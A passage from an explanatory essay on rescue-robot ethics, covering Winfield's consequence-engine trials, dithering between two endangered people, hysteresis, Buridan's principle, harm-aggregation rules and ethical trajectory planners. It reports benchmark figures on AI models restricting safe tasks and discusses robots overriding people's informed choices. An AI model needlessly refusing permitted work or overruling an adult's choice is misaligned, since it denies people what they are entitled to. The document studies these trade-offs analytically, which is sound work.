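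A faster robot could reach more people in time, but it would also hit them harder if it collided with them. Without that speed, the robot has to be nearby already or call out.

### When the forecast is wrong

The robots' forecasts relied on the assumptions that the proxy would keep walking straight at the same speed, did not know about the danger, and would turn or stop when the robot came near. These assumptions were largely true because the same researchers programmed both the robot and the proxy. The wheeled proxy's path was not perfectly straight, but frequent new forecasts corrected for this. Vanderelst and Winfield admitted in 2016 that a reliable general model of human behaviour would be "a daunting challenge", but they hoped that narrower models, such as those of factory workers or road users, would be enough.

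**False alarms.** When the woman is 3 metres from the hole, a straight-line forecast predicts a fall if her direction is within about 6 degrees of the hole's centre. Many people who have seen the hole will walk towards it and step around it in the last metre. If 99 in every 100 people who head for the hole do this, the robot will block 99 people needlessly for each one it saves.

If the robot waited until the woman was within a metre of the edge, it would avoid most of these false alarms. But she would then be less than 0.8 seconds from the edge, and a robot moving at 0.4 metres a second could cover only about 30 centimetres in that time. A slow robot therefore has to act on early forecasts, which are the least reliable.

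Modern AI models could use more information than direction and speed, such as whether the woman is looking at the hole, but they still raise many false alarms and miss many dangers. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them generated images of robots at work and asking how the robot should respond to an instruction. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model overall, restricted 49.2% of the single-image tasks that were safe to carry out and let through 4.6% of those that needed a refusal, a question or a precaution. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B restricted only 1.9% of the safe tasks but let through 64.7% of the others. These are not error rates for rescues, because the test concerned the robot's own tasks, but the designer of a rescue robot faces the same choice between needless interventions and missed dangers.

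**A person who speeds up.** Suppose the humanoid robot is 2 metres from a meeting point and the proxy is 1 metre from it. At their top speeds, the robot will arrive after 25 seconds and the proxy after 33. If the proxy doubles its speed after 10 seconds, it will pass the point at about 22 seconds, before the robot arrives. At the next forecast, the robot will look for a meeting point further along the path, but there may not be one before the danger. The 2019 robot's preference for arriving early would help here if it had time to spare.

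People may also change course because of the robot. In another experiment, Winfield had two robots with consequence engines approach each other, each assuming that the other would go straight. They passed without trouble in four of five runs, but in the fifth both turned into each other's path and did a brief "dance" before getting past, as pedestrians sometimes do. Someone who tries to step around a robot at the edge of a hole may not have room for these extra movements.

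**A person startled into the hazard.** The wheeled proxy turned away from an approaching robot, and the humanoid proxy stopped half a metre from the robot. A person might jump back instead. Suppose 1 in 100 people heading for the hole would fall in without help. If the robot saves that person but startles 2 in 100 into stepping backwards over the edge, it doubles the number of falls. The robot would not predict this, because its simulated person always reacts safely.

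The designer can reduce this danger by having the robot approach slowly, stop at a distance and stand between the person and the hole. These steps take time, which the robot has only if it is fast, starts close or acts on an early forecast.

### Recent tests on physical robots

Researchers have since tested robots that protect or warn people, but none of the robots in the studies below broke off another task to stand between a person and a hazard. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) probably came closest to testing this in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. They gave a Reachy Mini robot general responsibilities, without telling it what would happen or when to act. In 20 of the 60 cases, it had to respond to an emerging mistake or risk.

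Their system, ProAgent, responded on average 1.26 seconds too early or too late in these 20 cases, and scored 0.893 out of 1 for doing what was required. GPT-6 Astra's average timing error was 4.08 seconds and its score was 0.712. A person can walk about 1.6 metres in 1.26 seconds, so an error of that size could matter when someone is walking towards a hazard, though it hardly matters when someone is leaving without their phone.

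Large models may also be too slow. In a separate test on videos, three commercial models averaged between 14 and 20 seconds to begin a response, including network delays. ProAgent took about 1.1 seconds, because a small model decides when to respond and a larger one works out what to say or do. In recorded demonstrations, a robot approached someone who had slumped onto a sofa and stayed nearby. Yang and colleagues note that being close to a person does not show that the robot has helped.

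Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human*, tested a four-legged guide robot with sighted people wearing blindfolds. The robot could walk under a bent branch that would hit the person in the head. Combining its own sensors with a view from the person's height significantly reduced collisions. This is evidence that a robot can protect real people from a danger that does not threaten the robot itself, but guiding them safely was its task, so it did not have to leave its task to protect them. The robot arm in *RoboSafe* (2025) avoided causing harm by stopping itself from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube where it might hit someone, but it did not rescue anyone.

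Researchers can use virtual reality to study how people react to dangerous interventions. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), participants played a school shooter. A robot that approached them aggressively with lights and smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. The paper recommends checking whether smoke would slow the victims' escape, the same kind of side effect as startling someone into a hole.

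A physical test of the hole case would have to avoid endangering anyone. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) recommends starting such work in simulation and then using harmless substitutes, with procedures for stopping the robot. It also warns against treating measurements such as force as direct evidence about human injury. The same caution applies to results from tests with proxy humans, which could not be startled or hurt.

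### People who accept the risk

Suppose the forecast is right and the robot is fast enough, but the woman has seen the hole and means to jump across it. She knows she might fall and thinks the shortcut is worth the risk. A robot that scores outcomes only by injuries may block her way, just as it may block the engineer who intends to climb into the hole.

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot took account of what the proxy wanted by giving weight to its orders, but the software ignored those orders once it predicted danger to the proxy. Ignoring them looks right in the fourth experiment because the proxy did not know about the danger. If a person who did know had told the robot to go to B and then walked towards A, the same code would have made the robot stop her.

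*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) includes two examples of a robot refusing a command. A robot guide dog refuses a blind owner's command to go because going would be unsafe, and a household robot refuses to bring beer to an alcoholic. The blind owner would presumably withdraw the command if he knew about the danger, whereas the alcoholic may know what the beer will do to him and want it anyway. Only the second refusal is clearly paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choice for their own good.

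A robot can sometimes find out which situation it is in by asking. In some of Winfield's experiments, the robot called out "danger!" to the proxy. If the proxy answered "ok, understood", the robot changed its model of the proxy from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on towards the danger.

This is a sensible default for adults with time to answer. But a warning and a reply might take 2 seconds, during which the woman would walk 2.6 metres. Also, in the experiment the answer had only one meaning, whereas a distracted person may say "ok" without listening.

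Designers can also put respect for a person's choice into the score. In their 2016 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield discuss the Andersons' rule for a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. The robot accepts a refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below set thresholds, and otherwise keeps reminding her. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that this rule is easy to express in terms of consequences. However, the robot accepts her refusal only when little is at stake. Repeated reminders are still milder than blocking someone's path, because the patient can keep refusing.

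A penalty for overriding a choice would also apply when the risk is serious. Suppose blocking someone who has chosen a risk adds 3 points to the harm score and removes the risk completely. If a fatal fall scores 10, the robot will let her jump when her chance of a fatal fall is below 30% and block her when it is higher. It will apply the same threshold to a father climbing down after his child, although he has a far better reason to take the risk. The designer could make the penalty depend on the person's reasons, but the robot would then have to learn those reasons and judge how good they are.

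The alternative is a constraint that lets the robot warn an adult who understands the danger and chooses to go on, but does not let it block her. The robot then does not have to weigh injuries against choices, but it does have to tell who understands the danger, which it cannot do from someone's position and speed. If it blocks everyone who does not answer, it will stop a deaf worker who has read the warning sign, but letting silent people pass will fail those who did not hear the warning, who may need help most.

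*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* would let the user who gave a command override the machine's objection. This suits the robot's owner, but the woman at the hole may be a stranger who has given the robot no command, so the designer would have to extend the right to override to anyone whose path it blocks.

Perhaps the best compromise, when there is no time to talk first, is for the robot to block her briefly, tell her about the hole, and move aside if she insists. She loses a few seconds, and the decision remains hers. But the robot would also move aside for a confused patient who insisted just as firmly, unless hospital staff had already told it which patients not to let through.

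## Two people in danger and why the robot may save neither

With one proxy human heading for the hole, the wheeled robot of 2014 made the rescue every time. Winfield and colleagues then ran a third trial on the same apparatus with two proxies, which started at equal distances from the hole and pointed straight at it. Over 33 runs, Winfield and colleagues counted these results:

| Proxies saved | Runs | Share of runs |
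|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

With two proxies in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs. Adding the second proxy lowered the average number saved per run from one to 0.67 (22 of 66 proxies).

With only 33 runs, the true rate of complete failure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27% and 59%. It would probably be lower outside the laboratory, because Winfield and colleagues deliberately balanced the two dangers, and two people seldom approach a hole so symmetrically.

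In one failed run, the robot had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds but at 7.6 seconds had still not chosen which proxy to help. By 10.5 seconds it was too late to help either. The robot prevented no harm and still reached its goal at 21.2 seconds, about six seconds later than in the typical run with one proxy.

Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the forecast sometimes showed danger to one proxy slightly before the other. The consequence engine ran only twice a second, which could by chance give the robot time to commit to that rescue. In three runs, it finished the first rescue quickly enough to also reach the second proxy.

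They had considered programming a rule for choosing between the proxies but decided against it, because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The second reason is only half convincing. Whether to save a child before an adult is an ethical question, but hardly any ethicist would object to a rule that made the robot finish one rescue.

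### How dithering works

When Winfield and colleagues studied the videos, they saw the robot start towards one proxy, detect the other almost immediately and turn towards it. The robot had enough time to save one of them, but lost it by turning back and forth.

In a simplified example, Ann and Ben are walking towards a hole from opposite sides. The robot is midway between the two places where it could block them, 50 centimetres from each. It moves at 10 centimetres a second, roughly the top speed in the 2014 trials, and has 8 seconds to reach either place. At the first forecast, both rescues would score the same, but a tiny measurement error makes rescuing Ann score higher, and the robot sets off to block her. A later forecast has no record of that choice, and a new error makes rescuing Ben score higher.

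| Time | Robot's position | Time needed to reach Ann | Time needed to reach Ben | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Midway | 5 s | 5 s | 8 s |
| 1 s | 10 cm towards Ann | 4 s | 6 s | 7 s |
| 2 s | Midway | 5 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| 3 s | 10 cm towards Ben | 6 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| 4 s | Midway | 5 s | 5 s | 4 s |

At 3 seconds the robot can still save Ben. If it turns back towards Ann, it loses both.

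Starting afresh at every forecast helped the robot correct earlier errors when there was one proxy, but with two, it lets each new error undo the progress made in the last half-second.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes the same fault in robots navigating a simulated grid and calls it action flip-flop. It arises when two plans are nearly equal and the robot replans often without committing to either. Howard points out that this can waste critical time when the robot is near someone who needs help.

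### Two pulls

A robot can also fail both people without turning back and forth. The 2014 software steered the robot towards anyone in danger, but Winfield and colleagues do not give the exact function, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose Ann and Ben are 2 metres apart. For each position on the line between them, the software adds a penalty for the distance from Ann to a penalty for the distance from Ben. The robot goes to the position with the lowest total.

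| Robot's position | Total if the penalty is the distance | Total if the penalty is the distance squared |
|---|---|---|
| Beside Ann | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Half a metre from Ann | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 |
| Midway | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Beside Ben | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

If the penalty is the sum of the robot's distances to the two people, every position on the line between them scores the same, so the robot may stop anywhere or drift toward its goal, which has less weight. If the distances are squared, the midpoint scores best, so the robot drives there and waits while both people fall. Making the robot stick to its choice would not help, because that choice is the midpoint.

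A penalty that rises more and more slowly with distance avoids this. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, the total is about 1.41 beside either person and 2 midway between them. The robot would then choose a person, but it could dither because Ann and Ben would still tie.

### Values or single steps

The harm score is 20 if both people fall into the hole, 10 if one falls and 0 if neither does. A rule that adds harm in this way counts each rescue as an improvement and ranks two falls as the worst outcome, but a robot that follows it can still save neither person.

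With the squared penalty, the values are wrong, because being close to people is a poor substitute for rescuing them. Being a metre from both people helps neither if the robot has to be in someone's path to help. With the 8-second deadline, the values are sound, but the robot compares only its next steps and ignores where a series of steps leads. Each turn looks as good as carrying on, but four seconds of such choices lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start.

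Scoring whole plans would prevent this even if the robot kept no record of its choices. If its forecasts are accurate and it always takes the first step of a plan that would save someone, the rest of that plan will still be available at the next forecast, so it cannot lose both people. In the table, it would find at 3 seconds that only Ben was within reach, and would get to him at 7 seconds. But it would have wasted two of its three spare seconds, so a small forecasting error could still be fatal.

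A consequentialist might worry that sticking to an earlier choice gives weight to the past. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman defends a limited form of two-tier consequentialism, which offers agents with limited time and computing power a way around this. Roughly, consequences justify the agent's habits about when to reconsider its plans, and those habits then govern particular cases. He limits the theory to avoid "rule-worship", which means following a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. On this view, a robot may keep heading for Ann because robots that finish their rescues save more people, not because it owes her anything.

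Better measurement would not remove every tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses options that cannot be ranked, using John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son. Broome assumes that obeying is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as disobeying. Someone might say the same about sparing Ann a broken hip and sparing Ben a lasting psychological trauma. A single harm score will rank the two anyway, but that ranking depends on the designer's numbers and may change as easily as one produced by noise.

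### Remedies and their costs

A reader of Winfield's blog quoted Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it. Sticking to the choice matters more than making it at random. If the robot between Ann and Ben tossed a coin once, it would always save one of them. If it tossed a coin every half-second and moved 5 centimetres towards the person selected by each toss, it would reach one of them in time in only about 2.5% of cases. The drawback of a single toss is that nobody can predict or check which person the robot will save, although some people would consider a lottery the fairest method.

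Howard suggests breaking ties with a fixed order of preference, which makes the robot predictable. For example, it could always go to the person on its left, or to the one it detected first. But an order that applies only to exact ties will rarely be used, because measurement errors make almost every pair of scores slightly unequal. The designer therefore has to decide how close two scores must be to count as tied, and errors can then make the robot switch back and forth between treating them as tied and not tied. A fixed order also puts the same kind of person last every time.

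The robot can stick with its first choice by remembering whom it chose and switching only when the gain exceeds a set margin. Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that some such memory is needed for full protection against noise. If a controller chooses between two destinations using only its current measurements, arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep the robot near the boundary between the two choices indefinitely. This requires an unlucky sequence of errors, and the proof does not show how often one would occur.

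Their remedy is to store the controller's choice and change it only when the alternative is better by a set margin, a technique known as hysteresis. In their example, a robot arm carries objects to one of two places 2 units apart. For each place, the controller uses a measure that falls to zero as the arm arrives there. It may switch once the measure for its chosen place is 1.3 times the measure for the other, and must switch once it is more than twice the other. The arm then tolerates measurement errors of up to about 0.1 units. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2022) later used hysteresis to switch a simulated robot cleanly between heading for its target and avoiding obstacles.

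The margin has to compare a new option with the robot's earlier choice. In the 2017 humanoid robots, the 0.2 margin compared only the two best actions available at that moment. If saving Ann and saving Ben scored the same, the software would impose neither, and the robot would carry on to its goal.

A robot that sticks with its first choice may fail to prevent a worse harm when circumstances change. With a margin of 3 points, a robot on its way to prevent a harm of 4 will not switch to preventing a harm of 6, though it will switch for a fatal fall that scores 10. A larger margin protects against larger errors but makes the robot ignore larger differences between the harms people face. Howard would let the robot drop its commitment when a safety limit is at stake, when the gain is especially large or when new observations show that the options were never nearly equal. These exceptions seem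 sensible, but Howard proposed them for finding a route across a grid, not for rescues.

**Scoring complete rescue plans** is the only one of the four approaches that looks for a way to save both people. If Ann has 8 seconds and Ben has 16, the robot can save both by reaching Ann after 5 seconds and Ben after 15. If it goes to Ben first, Ann will fall. To compare these plans, the engine has to look at least 16 seconds ahead. With the 2014 robot's simulation budget, that cuts the number of options it can test from 30 to 18. Later parts of a forecast are also less reliable. The number of possible rescue orders grows from 2 for two people to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

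Scoring plans still leaves a tie when the robot can save only one of two people. The best design is probably for the robot to score complete plans, break a tie once, and keep to its choice unless a new plan is better by a clear margin.

### Buridan's principle

Even this design cannot guarantee a decision by a deadline. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (2012) argues that no physical system can always choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a quantity that varies continuously. The name comes from the fable of Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

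Lamport puts one bale at position 0, the other at position 1 and the donkey somewhere from 0 to 1. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. He assumes that its position after any given time depends continuously on where it started, so a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the result. As the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the donkey's position at that time therefore passes through every value in between. This means that, however long the donkey has had, some starting points leave it short of both bales. Lamport and Palais give a more general proof for devices that turn continuous inputs into discrete decisions in *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017, first circulated in 1976).

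Telling the robot to save Ann whenever it cannot decide does not solve the problem, because the robot must then decide whether it can decide, and that question has borderline cases too. Adding noise does not solve it either. Noise makes it impossible to keep the robot undecided on purpose, but it may also keep the robot undecided when it was about to choose. Deciding in advance does work, because it removes the decision, but a robot that always went to Ann would do so even when it could reach only Ben.

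This means that no robot's program can guarantee a choice in time from every possible starting position, though failures need not be common. Computer circuits have the same problem when a signal changes just as they read it. Lamport explains that engineers solve it by allowing a little more time, since the probability of remaining undecided falls exponentially. If it halved every microsecond, it would be below one in a billion after 30 microseconds. Lamport mentions a circuit that normally decides within a microsecond but that a clever test can delay for milliseconds. That delay would hardly matter to a robot with several seconds to spare.

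The principle therefore does little to excuse the 14 failures of 2014. The robot's software reached a new decision every half-second, but nothing in the program made it keep to any of them. If the robot remembered choosing Ann, the borderline would move to the point where Ben's advantage equals the margin for switching, and a robot that hesitated there would already be on its way to Ann.

Lamport notes that making the choice less discrete sometimes avoids the problem, as when someone who cannot choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. A robot that goes halfway to Ann and halfway to Ben saves neither, but it can shout a warning that reaches both at once. If the warning makes them pause, the robot also gains time to reach one of them.

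## Who should bear a harm that cannot be avoided

When Ann and Ben faced the same fall, the robot only had to pick one of them and stick to its choice. Choosing is harder when people face different injuries, or when more people are in danger in one place than in another. Suppose a hospital robot has time either to stop a woman from stepping into an open lift shaft or to stop a trolley that is rolling slowly towards three people somewhere else. The robot caused neither danger, so the distinction between doing harm and allowing it does not determine whom it should help. Somebody will get hurt whatever it does, so its rule has to compare the harm to the woman with the harm to the three people.

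### Four rules and two cases

A designer could choose among at least four rules:

- Least total harm: add up everyone's harm scores and choose the action with the lowest sum.
- Least harm to the worst-off person: find the highest individual score under each action and choose the action for which it is lowest.
- Fewest people harmed: count everyone who gets hurt, however badly, and choose the lowest count.
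- An equal chance for each: draw lots, so that everyone has the same chance of escaping harm.

In the first case below, the robot has to choose between a woman's fatal fall and three low-speed collisions. In the second, a trolley is heavy and fast enough to kill five people.

| Rule | One fatal fall (10) or three collisions (4 each) | One death (10) or five deaths (10 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | One fatal fall, since 10 is less than 12 | One death, since 10 is less than 50 |
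| Least harm to the worst-off person | Three collisions, since 4 is less than 10 | Indifferent, since the highest score is 10 either way |
| Fewest people harmed | One fatal fall | One death |
| An equal chance for each | Toss a coin | Toss a coin |

Letting the woman die to spare three people a bump looks plainly wrong. The rule of least total harm gives this answer partly because of how the harms are scored. If a death scored 1,000, it would take 251 collisions to outweigh it. Counting the people harmed gives the same bad answer on any scale, because a bruise counts as much as a death.

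The worst-off rule handles the first case well but gives no reason to save the five people in the second. A common repair is to break ties by comparing the second-worst-off person under each action, then the third, and so on. If one person dies, the second-worst-off person is safe, but if five die, that person dies too, so the repaired rule favors saving the five. But it would also require accepting a harm of 9 to each of a million people to spare one other person a harm of 10.

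The 2015 filter of Dennis and colleagues adds harm scores across all the humans, so it would let the woman fall. They chose to add scores partly to minimise the number of people harmed, but a sum does not always do that. Two collisions total 8 and one fatal fall totals 10, so the filter would choose the collisions, which hurt two people rather than one. That is surely the better choice, but the rule behind it is to minimise total harm. Their engine also reports outcomes for humans as a group, so the total is 14 whether one woman is hit and then falls or one woman is hit and another falls. A designer who wanted to protect the worst-off person would first have to make the engine report each person's outcomes separately.

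### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a scarce drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, because each person stands to lose the same thing, a life, and nobody suffers all five deaths. Taurek also argued that if the drug belonged to the one, that person could take it without wronging the five. He thought this would be hard to explain if five deaths were simply worse than one.

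Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that the owner's permission to save himself shows only that people may give their own lives special weight, and that five deaths can still be worse than one. A robot choosing among other people's lives could not use that permission. Parfit also argued that counting each person once treats people equally, as a coin toss does, and that the five then outweigh the one.

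Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defended saving the larger group without adding up losses. If a robot can save either Ann or Ben, their claims balance, and it can toss a coin. If Carol is standing next to Ben and the robot could save them both, but it still tosses a coin, Carol can complain that her life counted for nothing in the decision. Michael Otsuka objected that Carol's claim tips the balance only in combination with Ben's, so the argument still depends on adding. A designer need not resolve this dispute, because adding up losses and the Kamm-Scanlon argument both favor saving the larger group when everyone faces the same harm.

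Kamm also discusses a compromise, a lottery in which each group's chance of being saved is proportional to its size. The table compares this lottery with the other procedures when the robot can save either one person or five.

| Procedure | Chance that the five live | Expected deaths | Chance of dying for someone equally likely to be any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 3 | 50% |
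| Proportional lottery | 83% | 1.67 | 28% |
| Save the larger group | 100% | 1 | 17% |

The last column gives everyone a reason to accept the rule in advance, provided they are equally likely to end up in any of the six positions. A night porter who always works alone has no such reason, because he will nearly always be the one who bears the harm.

These arguments concern equal harms. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) considers unequal ones through the example of Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. Kamm similarly argues that when we can save only one of two people, the chance to also cure a third person's sore throat should not decide whom we save. Both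 views are compatible with adding up harms that are smaller than death but still comparable with it, such as paralysis.

A robot could approximate this by adding up only the harms that are at least, say, half as bad as the worst one at stake. If a death counts as 10 and a collision as 4, it would save the woman from the lift shaft no matter how many people the trolley bumped. It would also save five lives rather than one. The rule seems to give the right answer in both cases, which none of the original four rules does.

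Its rankings can form a cycle. Suppose a death scores 10, a lost leg 6 and a broken wrist 3.5.

| Comparison | Scores that count | Less bad option |
|---|---|---|
| One death or two lost legs | 10 against 12 | One death |
| Two lost legs or four broken wrists | 12 against 14 | Two lost legs |
| Four broken wrists or one death | 0 against 10 | Four broken wrists |

If all three options are open, each is worse than one of the others. Bremner and colleagues excluded circular rankings from their proof, but they can arise here. The robot could instead set the cut-off once for the whole list, and would then choose the broken wrists. But if the option involving a death were no longer available, it would switch from the wrists to the legs, although nothing about either had changed.

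### What the German commission allowed

Germany's transport minister appointed a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. The panel's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) strictly prohibits choosing between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

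The two statements are compatible because a programmer who tells every car to injure as few people as possible does not know at the time who will benefit. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including the people it later fails to protect. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. It had in mind programming that would accept damage to property to prevent injury, accept injury to prevent death, and keep the number of people injured or killed as low as possible. A hospital robot with these priorities would let the trolley bump three people and save the woman.

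The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. Saving the larger group lowers the average risk in the hospital, but it does little for the night porter, who is regularly alone. A designer who relied on this argument would have to check who else is in that position.

The commission refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others in an emergency. It cited a 2006 judgment on aviation security, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments. The commission added that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that examines the particular circumstances afterwards may find him not culpable. It doubted that anyone could turn such a verdict into instructions written beforehand.

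It treated separately the cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought it would seem reasonable in these cases to choose the action that leads to the fewest deaths, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study. The robot's choice between the woman and the five people is such a case, because all six were in danger before the robot arrived and it would kill none of them. The prohibition on offsetting therefore does not settle most rescue cases.

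### Spreading risk among road users

When a car moves a little closer to a cyclist to stay clear of a lorry, it shifts some risk from one person to another. Such choices are far more common than a choice between two certain deaths, which a car seldom faces. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that compares these risks. At each step it generates many possible paths, estimates the risk that each path creates for every road user, and takes the path that scores best among those that meet its safety requirements.

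The risk to a person at any moment is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do:

*R* = *p* × *H*

The risk of a path is the highest risk at any point along it. The harm *H* runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a statistical model fitted to American crash records. It depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a stationary cyclist at 10 metres a second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres a second and the car's by about 0.6. The model also treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people inside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left open whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

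The cost of the risks combines four principles:

*J*(risk) = *w*(B) × *J*(B) + *w*(E) × *J*(E) + *w*(M) × *J*(M) − *w*(B) × *J*(R)

- *J*(B) is the average risk to all road users, so minimising it minimises total expected harm.
- *J*(E) is the average difference in risk between two road users, which is a measure of inequality.
- *J*(M) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power of at least 1.
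- *J*(R) is a discount for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, e.g. because they broke a traffic rule.

A fifth principle, a maximum acceptable risk, rules out some paths before the planner compares costs.

To apply the formula to the lift shaft and trolley cases, suppose the harms are certain, the power and all weights are 1, nobody is responsible, and each harm score is divided by 10 to fit the scale.

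| Cost | One fatal fall | Three collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Greatest harm | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 0.90 |

The planner would choose the death if it used only the average, but the inequality and the greatest harm outweigh the average. When the choice is between one death and five, the inequality and the greatest harm are the same either way, so the planner goes by the average and saves the five. The combination gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but only with suitable weights. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and thought society should set the real ones.

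The inequality cost can make the planner increase one person's risk without reducing anyone else's, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one cyclist has a risk of 0.1 and another 0.3. A different path would raise the first cyclist's risk to 0.3 and leave the second's unchanged. The average would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, but the difference would fall from 0.2 to zero. With equal weights, the sum of the two costs would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, so the planner would choose the more dangerous path. With two people, the designer can prevent this by giving inequality less than half the weight of the average.

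Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Other road users faced significantly lower risks under the ethical planner, and pedestrians and cyclists gained most. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because a collision hurts them more.

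The simulated accidents support this less clearly. Other road users suffered about the same harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The ethical planner's advantage appears mainly in the risks it estimates, which it was built to reduce. The tests also left out the responsibility discount, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. The researchers' university, TUM (2023), announced plans to test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

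Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, mention the objection that some of the planner's principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose one another. The principles about average harm and greatest harm conflict in the case of the lift shaft. They themselves object that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may estimate a very low risk of collision, while the other driver, who did not see it coming, has good reason to feel endangered.

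Tolksdorf and colleagues calculated two risks for each pair of road users, one based on the car's data on the other vehicle and one based on what the other driver probably knows about the car. They tested three planners in 683 scenarios. The egoistic planner counted only the car's risk, the altruistic planner counted only the risk to others, and the collective planner used the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the average risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it exposed the car to much more risk and often lowered others' risk only slightly further.

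In one merging scenario, the collective planner also accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could anticipate its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' level of uncertainty about the car by hand, because models of what drivers expect are still rudimentary. The other vehicles also did not react to the car. The figures are averages, so some individuals may have ended up with more risk.

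The altruistic planner's poor result matters for a car with passengers, but much less for a hospital robot with nobody on board. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) would extend the comparison to people whom the vehicle affects only indirectly, and notes that different groups may rank safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently.

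### The rider with the helmet

Noah Goodall and Patrick Lin, who both write about the ethics of self-driving cars, discuss a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Suppose the collision would have a 20% chance of killing the rider with the helmet and a 40% chance of killing the other. A car that minimises expected harm will steer towards the rider with the helmet.

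Combining principles does not help the rider with the helmet. Under the worst-off rule, these risks also lead the car to hit him. So does a rule that minimises inequality, because the gap between the two riders' risks is 20 percentage points if the car hits him and 40 if it hits the other rider. Counting the people harmed gives a tie. Only a lottery gives both riders an equal chance of being hit.

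Most people find it unfair to target someone because he took precautions. Doing so might also be self-defeating if riders heard about the policy and stopped wearing helmets, or if drivers avoided buying safer cars.

A consequentialist can reply that the robot should follow the policy with the best results overall, including any effect on whether riders wear helmets. That is correct, but the effect may be tiny, because a helmet protects its wearer in every ordinary crash and hardly anyone will ever meet a car that has to choose between two riders. If the policy would not change anyone's behaviour, this reply does not answer the complaint about fairness.

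Designers can also withhold information about helmets from the car. The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues has no input for helmets, so two otherwise identical riders would get the same score. The drawback is that a car choosing between them at random would kill with an average probability of 30% instead of 20%. A coarser version of the problem also remains, because the model still shifts risk from cyclists to people in cars, who have more protection. That seems easier to defend, because cars bring most of the danger to the road. For this reason, the planner's responsibility principle assigns motor vehicles a small share of responsibility, depending on their mass.

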